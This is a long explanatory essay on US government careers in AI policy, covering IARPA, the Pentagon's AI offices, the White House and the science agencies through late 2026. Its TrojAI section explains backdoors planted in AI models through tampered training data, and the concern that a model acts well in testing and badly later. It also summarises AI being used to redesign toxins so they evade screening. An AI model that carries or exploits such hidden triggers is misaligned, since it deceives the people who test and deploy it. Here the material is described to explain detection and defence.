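AI has since made the problem harder. Palya and Nelson summarize a study in which Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that they would keep their function but look different to screening tools. The weakest tool flagged only 31 percent of the redesigned toxins judged most likely to work, but it flagged 99 percent after its developers changed the algorithm. Palya and Nelson add that experts still lack a usable definition of a dangerous sequence, so neither regulators nor companies know exactly what to screen for.

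It's harder to say how much of the progress depended on Julias or on IARPA. DNA companies had issued voluntary screening standards in 2009 and had their own reasons to improve them. The Heilmeier questions don't help because none of them covers whether the work would happen anyway, as Matheny pointed out to Statecraft. An extra manager probably makes the most difference when the agency is short of them. Rahmer recalled that after the move to Bethesda and the pandemic, IARPA struggled to hire managers and start programs, and had to return unspent money.

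### A forecasting tournament that beat its target

IARPA's best-known program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), tested ways of predicting world events and began posing questions in 2011. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), IARPA asked about 100 to 150 questions a year. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, recruited thousands of people to answer them. Forecasters received $150 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and the best 20 appeared on a public ranking.

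The ranking used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a common version is:

*Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time, so confidence improves a forecaster's score only when it is justified.

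IARPA wanted a method that would beat the state of the art by more than 50 percent. The Good Judgment Project beat it by more than 70 percent, according to *ACE Forecasting*, a government case study. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) attributes the team's success to training people to avoid common biases, having them work in teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, putting the best into elite groups of "super forecasters", and improving the formula that combined their answers.

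The reason for combining answers is partly mathematical. Matheny described each judgment as the truth plus a random error plus a systematic bias. Averaging tends to cancel the random errors. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the random error in their average is about a tenth of one person's. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, so it helps to include people with different information and ways of thinking. Averaging a group of good forecasters worked better than picking the single best one.

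From about 2009 to 2019, thousands of intelligence analysts used crowdsourcing tools that had started at IARPA. Many had been reluctant to give numbers that someone could later score, but anonymity helped, according to the case study. The effort lapsed, and Matheny told Statecraft that US agencies seemed to have nothing similar. Britain's intelligence community had a similar effort, Cosmic Bazaar, which IARPA's work had prompted.

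Matheny's explanation was that managers have little motive to keep such a system going unless a senior official protects it and its budget. Leaders may also dislike a method that lets others grade their judgment. After leaving IARPA, Matheny worked at the NSC, where he would have liked a quick way to get crowd forecasts of a decision's consequences. Although he had championed the research a few years earlier, he couldn't rely on having its results at the White House.

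### TrojAI and IARPA's other work on AI

TrojAI came closer to what the career advisers had in mind. A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in an AI model, for example by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until it encounters the attacker's chosen trigger. An image classifier might read road signs correctly except when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it. TrojAI funded methods for detecting Trojans in finished models.

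Trojans are a security problem that an intelligence agency has its own reasons to solve, since it may use models that it didn't train. The problem partly overlaps with the worry that an advanced AI model might behave well in testing and badly later. But a detector that finds the kinds of Trojans its developers practiced on could miss new kinds, as well as bad behavior that nobody planted.

IARPA's *Our Program Managers* shows that in 2020 Jeff Alstott managed FOCUS and DIVA as well as TrojAI. Running several programs improves a manager's odds of having at least one success. If three programs each have an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49 percent.

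Much of IARPA's other AI work has used AI to collect or analyze intelligence. In 2020 IARPA described one program for searching large collections of video and another for extracting who did what to whom from text in several languages. IARPA has started roughly 90 programs, and its *Our Programs* highlights Babel, which developed speech recognition for languages such as Pashto. Someone who joins to work on AI safety will have colleagues who know a lot about AI, but most of them may be trying to make it more capable.

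### Starting as a contractor, and the value of a PhD

Someone who isn't ready to run a program can support a program manager as a systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA) contractor, an expert employed by a private firm. Matheny said that most people working at IARPA were contractors, because the agency needed more kinds of expertise than it could hire directly. They included computer scientists, biologists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

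Rahmer came to IARPA this way around the start of 2012. The first program needed someone who understood cyber operations, and Rahmer knew them from earlier intelligence work. The job was to assess the research teams' progress and give the program manager analysis to base decisions on. Matheny and another colleague, Dewey Murdick, then helped Rahmer develop the pitch for CAUSE.

A contractor doesn't control the budget, though, and few seem to have risen as far as Rahmer. IARPA's podcast host said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the agency's history had served as a technical SETA, a program manager and a leader. Other contractors may have become program managers without going further, so this doesn't show that promotion to program manager is rare. But anyone taking the job should probably do so for what it teaches rather than count on being promoted.

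In a June 2026 job notice for a program manager, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which includes IARPA, asks for "extensive knowledge" of the intelligence community and familiarity with federal purchasing law. A scientist coming straight from a university lab would have trouble showing either, but a few years as a contractor would help with both. The work often requires a clearance as well.

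A PhD is more useful here than on most routes into AI policy. Matheny said that program managers have typically finished graduate school in science or engineering and then spent a few years in a lab. ODNI requires program managers to have an advanced technical degree, so a master's can qualify, but it also wants "world-class knowledge" of the field. It requires IARPA's deputy director to have a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. People who want to fund research are therefore an exception to 80,000 Hours' current advice that PhDs generally aren't worth the time for a policy career.

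### How far research funding shapes policy

Matheny argued that IARPA also influenced policy directly, saying that it co-led the White House strategy for AI research and development, led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and advised the NSC. The claim is plausible, since a director who funds AI research is an obvious person to ask about research priorities. But Matheny made it in a talk given partly to recruit people, and didn't explain there what IARPA changed in the strategy.

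Even if IARPA's part was large, the example is narrow. A research strategy guides what agencies fund and doesn't regulate what companies build. Matheny was also IARPA's director at the time, so his involvement doesn't show that a typical program manager gets to write White House strategy.

Fun GCAT is better evidence than ACE for the value of program managers. Regulators and industry groups could hardly ask companies to screen short sequences before software could do it, so the program made a stricter standard practical by paying for that software. ACE's success was measured more clearly, but it had less lasting effect inside the US government because no senior official had to use its accurate forecasts. An AI safety program would face the same difficulty, since a good method for detecting Trojans changes little unless AI developers, or the agencies that buy from them, use it.

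### Working for intelligence and military users

Some people who worry about AI will object to whom the job serves, and a manager who wants to slow a dangerous technology may end up funding it. An IARPA program has to meet an intelligence need, and its approval depends partly on support from users. IARPA's biometric research supports border security as well as counterterrorism, and better speech or face recognition could help a government watch its own citizens.

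Secrecy adds to the risk. Matheny told Statecraft that officials overestimate their ability to keep secrets, and suggested assuming at least a 10 percent chance that a rival will steal a classified technology. At 10 percent, a technology isn't worth developing if its theft would do more than ten times as much harm as its use would do good. A rival could also mistake a defensive program for weapons work and build a weapon in response.

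As director, Matheny added questions about these dangers to Heilmeier's list. Managers had to consider how soon another country or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether IARPA would regret having developed it if it leaked, and whether defenses could be developed first. These are unusually good questions for a funding agency to ask, but they depended on a particular director, and Matheny said that the research agencies still rarely assign anyone to work out how an enemy would respond to a program's success.

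There is also a good case for taking the job. Intelligence agencies, like everyone else, need AI that attackers can't sabotage. Rahmer said that most of IARPA's work is unclassified, which lets outsiders build on it, as DNA companies did with Fun GCAT's tools. IARPA will probably spend its money on some program whether or not a safety-minded scientist applies. The job looks much more worthwhile for someone who already has a defensive idea that an intelligence agency would want than for someone who would have to take over whatever program needs a manager.

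### IARPA in late 2026

IARPA has moved from ODNI's Policy & Capabilities Directorate to its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, which Ricky Gill leads. ODNI's *Acquisition Business Manager Job in Bethesda, MD* (2026), a notice that opened in March, still listed IARPA under the directorate. By June, the notice for a program manager listed it under the office, and ODNI now includes it among the office's components. The office also works on supply chains, foreign investment and support for trade negotiations. ODNI's description of the office gives no budget or staff figure for IARPA.

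The newest AI programs are closer to immediate use than the ones Matheny described. In April, IARPA (2026) announced five under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator, which aims to close the gap between new technology and its use by intelligence agencies. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes what they do:

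- ARCADE helps engineers design electrical circuits.
- COSMIC uses AI agents to answer intelligence questions from satellite and other location data.
- DECIPHER interprets slang and coded language.
- LocUS works out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images.
- MOVES assesses neurological conditions from video.

None of the five is mainly about making AI itself safe or secure. IARPA is funding them through flexible prototype agreements, which are meant to speed up awards and attract companies that don't usually work for the government. In July it also opened a digital marketplace that connects companies with intelligence agencies' needs (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). If this becomes the agency's main way of working, managers may have less room to pursue strange ideas that take five years to test.

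That hasn't happened yet, at least on paper. The June notice still offers terms of three to five years, and applicants still compete partly on their pitch for a new program. ODNI's *R&D Program Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $169,279 to $197,200 and rules out telework, which Rahmer had considered important for attracting people from industry. Applicants must also write a short essay on how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, so scientists who once saw the post as a fairly nonpolitical way to fund research now have to address politics in the application.

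In October, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, whose office oversees IARPA, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. An IARPA manager with useful findings about AI now works, several levels down, for the official who runs the White House's AI policy discussions.

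## Choosing a defense post: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's policy offices

The Pentagon splits authority over AI among offices that build or buy systems, offices that write policy, and an office that studies the distant future. Civilians who work on AI there therefore seldom have a single program and budget, as a program manager at IARPA does. The career advisers recommended all three kinds of office. Todd named the JAIC and the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2021, and Brundage and Matheny both named the Office of Net Assessment in 2017.

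Suppose the Army wants a drone that can keep finding and attacking targets after it loses contact with its operator. People in three kinds of defense post could influence the project, though none of them could order the drone or cancel it. Someone in an office that builds AI might help choose the software company and the tests its software has to pass. Someone on the policy staff would help work out whether the weapon needs special approval, and might draft the paper that senior officials read before approving it. An analyst at the Office of Net Assessment could commission a study of what happens once China has the same drone.

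The Office of the Secretary of Defense is an entire layer of the department rather than a single office, so advice to work there is not very specific. Its senior civilians include an under secretary for policy, whose staff deals with autonomous weapons, and an under secretary for research and engineering, who now oversees the Pentagon's central AI office.

### The JAIC, 2018 to 2022

The defense department set up the JAIC in June 2018 to move AI from the laboratory into use, and that year's defense law gave it a legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center belonged to the chief information officer, who manages the department's computers and networks. Its job included coordinating AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year.

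The center also ran large projects of its own on problems that the military services shared. Early ones dealt with predictive maintenance (working out which part of a machine will fail before it does), disaster relief, troops' health, and office processes. A recruit who worried about superhuman AI could therefore have spent 2019 predicting which engine parts would fail. That work could still have been useful, since it would have shown them how the military buys software and why a good prototype may never reach its intended users, but it was far from the problems that Brundage had called long-term.

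Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chairman and Matheny among its members. The commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) repeats the advice that the JAIC's director should report to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and that the post should continue to go to a three-star officer with extensive operational expertise.

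The first recommendation suggests that the commission thought the center was too far from the top to have enough influence. The second mattered to anyone choosing a career because it would have kept the director's job, which the commission was trying to strengthen, closed to civilians. Jack Shanahan, the first director, was an Air Force lieutenant general, and Michael Groen, who took over in 2020, was a Marine lieutenant general. Civilians could still have risen to other senior posts at the JAIC.

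The same report describes a problem that recruits at any level would have met. Research money runs out when a prototype is finished, and if no one has budgeted for the next stage, the project can stall before anyone tries it under realistic conditions. The commission proposed a fund to cover the gap and wanted to give it to the under secretary for research and engineering rather than to the JAIC. It also found that the government had a major shortage of people who understood AI. This supports the advisers' view that technically trained recruits were scarce, though the commission wanted them mainly to put AI to use faster.

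### The 2020 ethics principles

The JAIC's closest brush with AI safety came in February 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the system works, and its methods and data are open to audit.
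- **Reliable:** the system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The last of these overlaps most with the career advisers' worries about AI acting against its makers' intentions. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the principles after a long consultation, and the JAIC then coordinated the work of putting them into practice.

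That may still have been the better job. The words "reliable" and "governable" don't specify how often a system may fail or how quickly an operator must be able to shut it down. Whoever turns them into a contract requirement or a test has to pick numbers, and a contractor will build to those numbers. But this influence lasts only as long as someone senior insists on the tests. The principles also had some use as a common reference outside the department. In an annex to its October 2020 report, the commission set its own guidance on responsible AI beside such principles.

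### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Todd's list of recommendations, which included the JAIC, appeared in November 2021. About a month later, on December 8, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO as the center's successor.

Hicks was trying to give AI more weight. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary. According to DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, it combined the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's team, a data platform called Advana, and the Maven program. Its duties ranged from strategy and policy to data systems and rapid technical help in a crisis. Civilians have led it. Craig Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2022, Radha Plumb and Doug Matty followed, and Cameron Stanley has the job now. With four chiefs in under five years, a staff member who had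 won one chief's trust would soon have had to start again with the next.

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, beneath the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion." Shanahan, by then retired, argued that whatever the intent, troops would conclude that AI wasn't a priority. The CDAO (2025) announced that the move would speed up AI adoption across the department, and a defense official told DefenseScoop that it wouldn't add layers of review.

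There is a precedent on Shanahan's side. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence." Congress later required its director to report straight to the secretary. Yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since put the unit's operations under that under secretary, Emil Michael, as well. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* groups it with the CDAO, DARPA and several other bodies. (The defense department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

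Shanahan's prediction looks doubtful so far, judging by how much AI the military uses. The CDAO's own timeline shows that after the move it launched GenAI.mil, which gives military, civilian and contract staff access to generative AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that use of the Maven Smart System has surged this year. Maven is Palantir software that helps commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence. The office's products have evidently spread despite its lower rank, but the extra level is a real loss for staff who wanted to raise a concern with the deputy secretary.

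Most recently, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so the new name doesn't mean that the office works on superintelligence as AI researchers use the word. Its stated mission is to give troops AI "at speed and scale."

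Applicants now have less information about the CDAO's leaders. Its old website listed the directors of Maven and the department's main data platform, deputies for warfighting, intelligence and administration, and a deputy for policy. The new one lists only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent couldn't get the Pentagon to confirm who runs Maven, and an anonymous source said that its director had left the role and that several other senior jobs were empty. Matheny had advised people to find the biographies of officials they might want to imitate and "reverse engineer" them, which is hard to do when the office lists so few of its officials. The vacancies could be an opportunity, but an applicant would want to know why the last person left.

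### The Office of Net Assessment

Matheny told the 2017 audience that the Office of Net Assessment was one of the most unusual and most important organizations in government. He gave examples of the questions it studied, such as which future weapons might upset nuclear deterrence and what would happen if a nuclear-armed country miscalculated.

A net assessment compares the United States with a rival over time, and covers more than the number of tanks or warheads on each side. Under the department's directive, the office was to assess the standing, trends and future prospects of American military power relative to that of other countries. Applied to AI, the method would compare chips and engineers, how far each country's generals would trust a machine, and how each country might respond to the other's advances. The office looked 20 to 30 years ahead, often with the help of outside contractors.

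The office did this with a staff of about a dozen and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that also appeared on Brundage's list of places to work. That budget is less than one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spends. It comes to about $1.7 million per staff member, well under half of what 80,000 Hours' table assigns to the average federal employee in Washington. If Matheny was right about the office's importance, it has more influence than its budget suggests, as OSTP does.

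It is difficult to check whether Matheny was right. CNAS's writers credit the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades and repeatedly reshaping American strategic thinking, but they were defending it after it had been ordered closed. The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that many of the office's studies were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether a study changed a secretary's mind or went unused.

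On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office closed. His memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), reassigned its civilians within the department, returned its military staff to their services, and canceled related contracts. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that politics was at least part of the reason. It cited a department social media post from the next day that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax," a phrase Trump's supporters use for the investigations into the 2016 campaign.

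The office's later status is less clear. The reference article *Office of Net Assessment* says that Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget, and cites a Washington Post report of October 24, 2025 whose headline includes the words "restores, downgrades." But an official list of key posts dated August 5 (Department of Defense, 2026) puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions." These can both be true, because the downgrade may have abolished the position of director, who used to advise the secretary and deputy secretary personally, and left a smaller team at a lower level. If so, the office survives but no longer gives a few long-range thinkers direct access to the secretary, which was the reason to recommend it.

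The Office of Net Assessment looked like a safe choice in 2017. It had existed since 1973 and had had only two directors, the first of whom, Andrew Marshall, stayed for over 40 years. Despite its longer record, it was later dispersed by a single memo, while the newer JAIC's work passed to a larger successor.

### Who writes the rules on autonomous weapons

Brundage recommended the office of the under secretary for policy because of its influence over autonomous weapons. The main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person once they are switched on.

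The directive doesn't ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." For the most sensitive kinds, a small group of senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. Some weapons are exempt, such as defenses that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

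This gives the policy staff two kinds of work. The first is working on the text itself, where small choices of wording matter a lot. For example, "appropriate" could mean that a person approves each shot, or that a person decides in the morning which valley the drones may attack in. The second is working on individual cases, for which the staff prepares the questions that the approving officials will ask. A junior civilian doesn't make the decisions in either kind of work, but may well write the first draft.

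Opportunities to change the directive are rare. More than ten years passed between its first version and its revision. If that pace continued, someone who spent five years on the staff would have roughly an even chance of being there for a rewrite. A career civil servant who stayed for fifteen would almost certainly see one, and would remember the reasons for the old wording. The advice to stay longer therefore suits this subject better than Matheny's two-year stint.

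Individual cases should come up more often as drones get cheaper. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that Replicator, the program through which Hicks was trying to field large numbers of drones, could force those decisions. The pressure to make them has grown considerably since.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026 Hegseth created a drone office and gave it authority that had belonged to the military services (Scanlon 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). On September 30 he announced a larger change, a command that would bring the military's drone efforts together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own matching command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of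 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker 2026).

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up, and its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they plan to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, and have the command working in an initial form by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this type. If it doesn't, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary can delegate whatever powers are already available.

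Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." The statement doesn't mention human judgment, but that may mean little, since a mission statement is one sentence and the directive is a separate document. The organization chart is more worrying because the people who want more autonomous weapons quickly now have direct access to the secretary and will soon have a four-star commander representing them. The policy staff will presumably have more weapons to review and less time for each one. The staff's influence will depend on whether Hegseth and Feinberg treat the reviews as a safeguard or a delay.

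For a civilian who cares about those rules, the new command makes the policy office a more important place to work, and probably a more frustrating one. Jobs at the command would suit people who can buy and test equipment fast. Some of them could do useful safety work there, because any commander would consider a weapon that attacks the wrong target a failure. They would have a harder time arguing that the military should do without a weapon that works.

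### What a 2019 recruit would have kept

A civilian who joined the JAIC in 2019 and stayed would, by late 2026, have worked for an office with three successive names, which reported first to the chief information officer, then to the deputy secretary, and then to the under secretary for research and engineering. They would probably have kept a job through the first change because Hicks made the CDAO the JAIC's legal successor, and a career civil servant doesn't leave merely because the chief does. They would also know how the Pentagon tests and pays for AI, which few people outside it know.

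The recruit's contacts would have held up less well. Shanahan retired, and every head of the CDAO before Stanley has moved on. People in the middle ranks tend to stay longer than chiefs, so a mid-level colleague from 2019 may have been a more useful contact than the director. Rank inside the JAIC would have counted for less once it became one of several groups in a merged office. Any influence the recruit had over how to apply the ethics principles would have depended on whether the new leaders still wanted to apply them.

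A few careers show that skills learned in one defense organization can remain useful outside it. Bonnie Evangelista helped found Tradewinds, a marketplace through which the Pentagon buys commercial AI, and in October 2026 moved to the new drone office to run its purchasing, according to *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026). West went from directing the Defense Innovation Unit to Project Agincourt. Analysts from Net Assessment also left with knowledge they could use elsewhere. The strategist Paul Bracken wrote in 2006 that net assessment was part of the language of the department's senior leaders, and that officers who didn't know it would struggle to talk to them.

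These people found good jobs, and reporters rarely write about those who drifted into dull ones or quit. Evangelista and West are also skilled at getting technology to troops quickly, which every recent defense secretary has wanted more of. Someone who specializes in finding reasons to hold a system back has fewer places to use that skill. Testing is perhaps the best compromise for such a person, since builders and regulators both need to know whether a system works and when it fails.

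The advisers were right that the Pentagon would matter for AI, and the skills they told people to build there are mostly still useful. Their recommendations of specific offices held up less well. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours now warns that it's hard to know which places will matter most in five years. How much harm naming an office could do depended on the reader's timetable. Someone who joined the JAIC in 2019 for the sort of two-year stint Matheny described would have finished months before it ceased to exist, while someone who started a five-year PhD in 2018 to work there would have graduated too late.

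## Choosing a White House or science agency post

The three White House offices on the advisers' lists have lasted far longer than the JAIC did. The NSC dates from 1947, OMB from 1970 and OSTP from 1976, so a newcomer in 2017 could safely assume that all three would still exist in ten years. Their future influence was harder to predict, because an office this close to the president loses influence as soon as the president starts listening to someone else.

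### What each White House office can do

OSTP advises the president on science and technology. Its staff can propose an initiative, call agencies to a meeting or draft a line for a speech, but as Baker and Ball pointed out, they control little or no money. The office also grows and shrinks. Tom Kalil, a deputy director there for all eight Obama years, said it grew from about 40 people to more than 100 in that time (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*).

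The NSC influences policy mainly through meetings. Its staff bring the security agencies together, set the agenda and prepare the papers that go to the president.

OMB has the strongest formal powers of the three. Agencies need its approval for their budget requests and major regulations, and 80,000 Hours says it plays a significant role in how the executive branch uses and buys AI. Congress makes the final funding decisions, but if OMB cuts an idea from the president's budget proposal, someone in Congress has to push to restore it.

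### How an issue reaches the president

Kalil described how a dispute between agencies can move up to the president. For example, the Commerce Department might want to stop an American company from selling foreigners access to a powerful AI model, while the State Department thinks this will offend allies. The dispute starts in an interagency working group. If the group can't agree and the issue is important enough, it goes to the Deputies Committee, which includes the deputy national security adviser and the deputy secretaries of state and defense. Above the deputies are the secretaries themselves, known as the principals, and then the president. The national security adviser tries to settle each dispute at the lowest level possible, and Obama used to complain that he saw only the really hard ones.

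The best place to work may not be near the top. An official quoted in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* recalled that agencies below the White House had already settled the most important aspects of many White House decisions. That is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with how White House offices work. They have few staff and, as *The US AI policy landscape* notes, little view of what happens on the ground. In the example, engineers at Commerce would probably have written the definition of a "powerful" model before officials above them argued about whether to restrict the models that met it.

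The ladder is also less orderly in practice than it looks. As of June 2026, Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and secretary of state, so he ran one of the departments whose disputes he was supposed to settle.

### Kalil's advice on influence without a budget

Kalil worked in the White House for 16 years, first on Clinton's National Economic Council and then at OSTP. In the Clinton years he had a desk, a phone, a computer and a business card, but no staff. He came to see some advantage in this, because an official with a budget and staff for one subject gets strange looks for offering opinions on someone else's, while he could work on almost anything.

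His main advice was to know exactly what you want someone to do. Visitors would tell him their issue was important. When he agreed and asked what he should do about it, they would say he should make it a priority, and most couldn't explain what that would involve. He suggested imagining that the president has offered to call anyone for you, then working out whom the president should call and what to ask for. On AI safety, he thought a large group of AI researchers could make a significant difference by asking the government to double its spending, provided they listed the research directions and the cost, and somebody inside government championed the idea.

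A policy begins as a file on someone's computer, so Kalil found out who had the file. He got lines into the State of the Union address by asking the speechwriter. When he needed his boss to win over a cabinet member, he drafted the email for his boss to send. He liked to get events onto the president's calendar because everyone then had to meet the deadline. He let other people take the credit if they cared about it more than he did.

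He also thought announcing a policy was only about a third of the work. Some agencies took a presidential order seriously and others did the minimum. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he described officials who left a meeting assuming that somebody was making progress, when that person had hit an obstacle and hadn't told them.

### How the nanotechnology initiative got its money

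Kalil's work on the National Nanotechnology Initiative is an example of these habits. In the late 1990s he asked scientists what might be possible if the government pushed to study matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. They answered in gigapascals and bits per cubic centimeter. He translated their answers into things a president could picture, such as a device the size of a sugar cube that stores the contents of the Library of Congress, or a material stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight.

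His colleagues had a reason to believe him because he had been right about the web. In 1993 he had seen an early browser running on DARPA's very fast internet connection and had gone around the White House explaining why it mattered. He also kept the initiative broad. It depended only on the idea that materials behave in new and useful ways at that scale, not on carbon nanotubes or any other single material turning out to be useful.

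Clinton announced the initiative in a speech at Caltech that Kalil had worked on, and warned that some of its goals might take 20 years. That timescale was part of the case for federal money, since few companies will wait so long for a return. The money came through the research agencies' budgets, so Kalil never needed a budget of his own. Civil servants at those agencies thought the initiative was a good idea and continued it under Bush, Obama and Trump. By 2019 Kalil put total funding at $23 billion, and FAS's *Tom Kalil* now gives a figure of $40 billion.

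Agencies would have spent some, perhaps most, of the $23 billion on similar research anyway. But if even 1 percent of it was money the field wouldn't otherwise have received, Kalil's efforts helped move $230 million to the field. That figure doesn't measure how much good the money did.

Kalil admitted that he was biased in favor of government careers and had been lucky, and one of his other efforts, to revive the American flat-panel display industry, achieved little. Maya Shankar, whom he hired in her late twenties, is better evidence that others could succeed as he did. She arrived with no budget and set up a team to apply behavioral science to government programs. She recruited 20 scientists, started 60 projects with agencies and got Obama to sign an executive order making the team official. Kalil preferred laws when he could get them, because a new president can cancel an executive order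 alone. He had helped pass a law letting agencies offer prizes for inventions, and they used that power more than 800 times.

It's less clear how well Kalil's methods would work for AI safety, since nanotechnology research met little opposition. He said that companies will go along with a White House request that suits them, but that you need a law to make them do something that cuts their share price by 20 percent. Someone who wants more safety research could copy his approach fairly directly, but delaying the release of a profitable model would require a law.

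### The science agencies

People who prefer technical work, such as testing models, may do better at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the Department of Energy than at the White House. Brundage and Matheny recommended the NSF, and the advisers recommended NIST and the Department of Energy later.

NSF pays for research at universities and had funded AI for decades before 2022. In 2020 it announced the first National AI Research Institutes, university centers that each receive about $20 million over five years. Many of NSF's leaders are professors on loan from their universities, including the head of its computer science division, who oversees about $1 billion.

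New fields have a harder time getting funding from NSF than from DARPA. Kalil explained that DARPA ends its projects after about four years, so about a quarter of its then $3.5 billion budget, or roughly $875 million, becomes available for new ideas each year. NSF won't stop funding physics to make room, so a new field usually needs new money, but once it's in, it tends to stay. Baker's notes suggest that someone seeking money for research on how AI models work internally should consider whether to emphasize biased algorithms or reliability, depending on which of the two agencies they are pitching.

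NIST measures things and writes technical standards. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people far more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. In 2021 it began writing a voluntary guide to managing AI's risks, as Congress had instructed. None of this work concerned superhuman AI, but it used skills close to those needed to test a frontier model, such as deciding what to measure, getting companies to submit their products, and publishing results that the companies may not like.

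The Department of Energy operates on a larger scale. Its national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Summit at Oak Ridge, which was the fastest when it started up in 2018. The department has had its own AI office since Trump's first term. Three of the labs also design and maintain nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge, as few people outside government can, whether a chatbot's answer about such a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

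These agencies suit many technical people better than the NSC does because the slower pace Baker described leaves time to be thorough. Even in the White House, Kalil noticed that he could sometimes ask what to work on next, while a colleague at the NSC had to deal with whatever had happened in Bosnia that day. An engineer at NIST might get the two months they need to find out why a test gives odd results. However, somebody else usually picks the questions, and a standard may come out after the decision it could have informed.

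| Post | Reach | Usual time horizon | Job security | Dependence on the party in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Any agency, by persuasion | Days to 20 years | Low, with many short appointments | High |
| NSC | Security agencies | Hours to months | Low, though staff on loan can return to their agencies | High |
| OMB | Every agency that needs money or writes rules | The yearly budget | Fairly good for career staff | Moderate, since staff carry out the president's priorities |
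| NSF | University research | Several years to decades | Good for permanent staff, short for professors on loan | Fairly low |
| NIST | Companies that accept its tests and standards | Weeks for a model test, years for a standard | Normally good | Fairly low, but the White House can bypass it |
| Energy and its labs | Supercomputers and weapons science | Years | Varies, since outside contractors run most labs | Fairly low |

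The ratings are rough, and those for job security assume normal times. Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and also relies on career specialists, lost about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon places technical experts in government and was recruiting when it published the guide in June 2026, so it had a reason to stress how badly agencies need people.

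### Who decides AI policy in late 2026

President Trump has the final say, and he has used it. He canceled a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the draft of an order on AI security, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). On June 2 he signed a version that encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days, so anyone who had argued for the longer period was overruled at a senior level.

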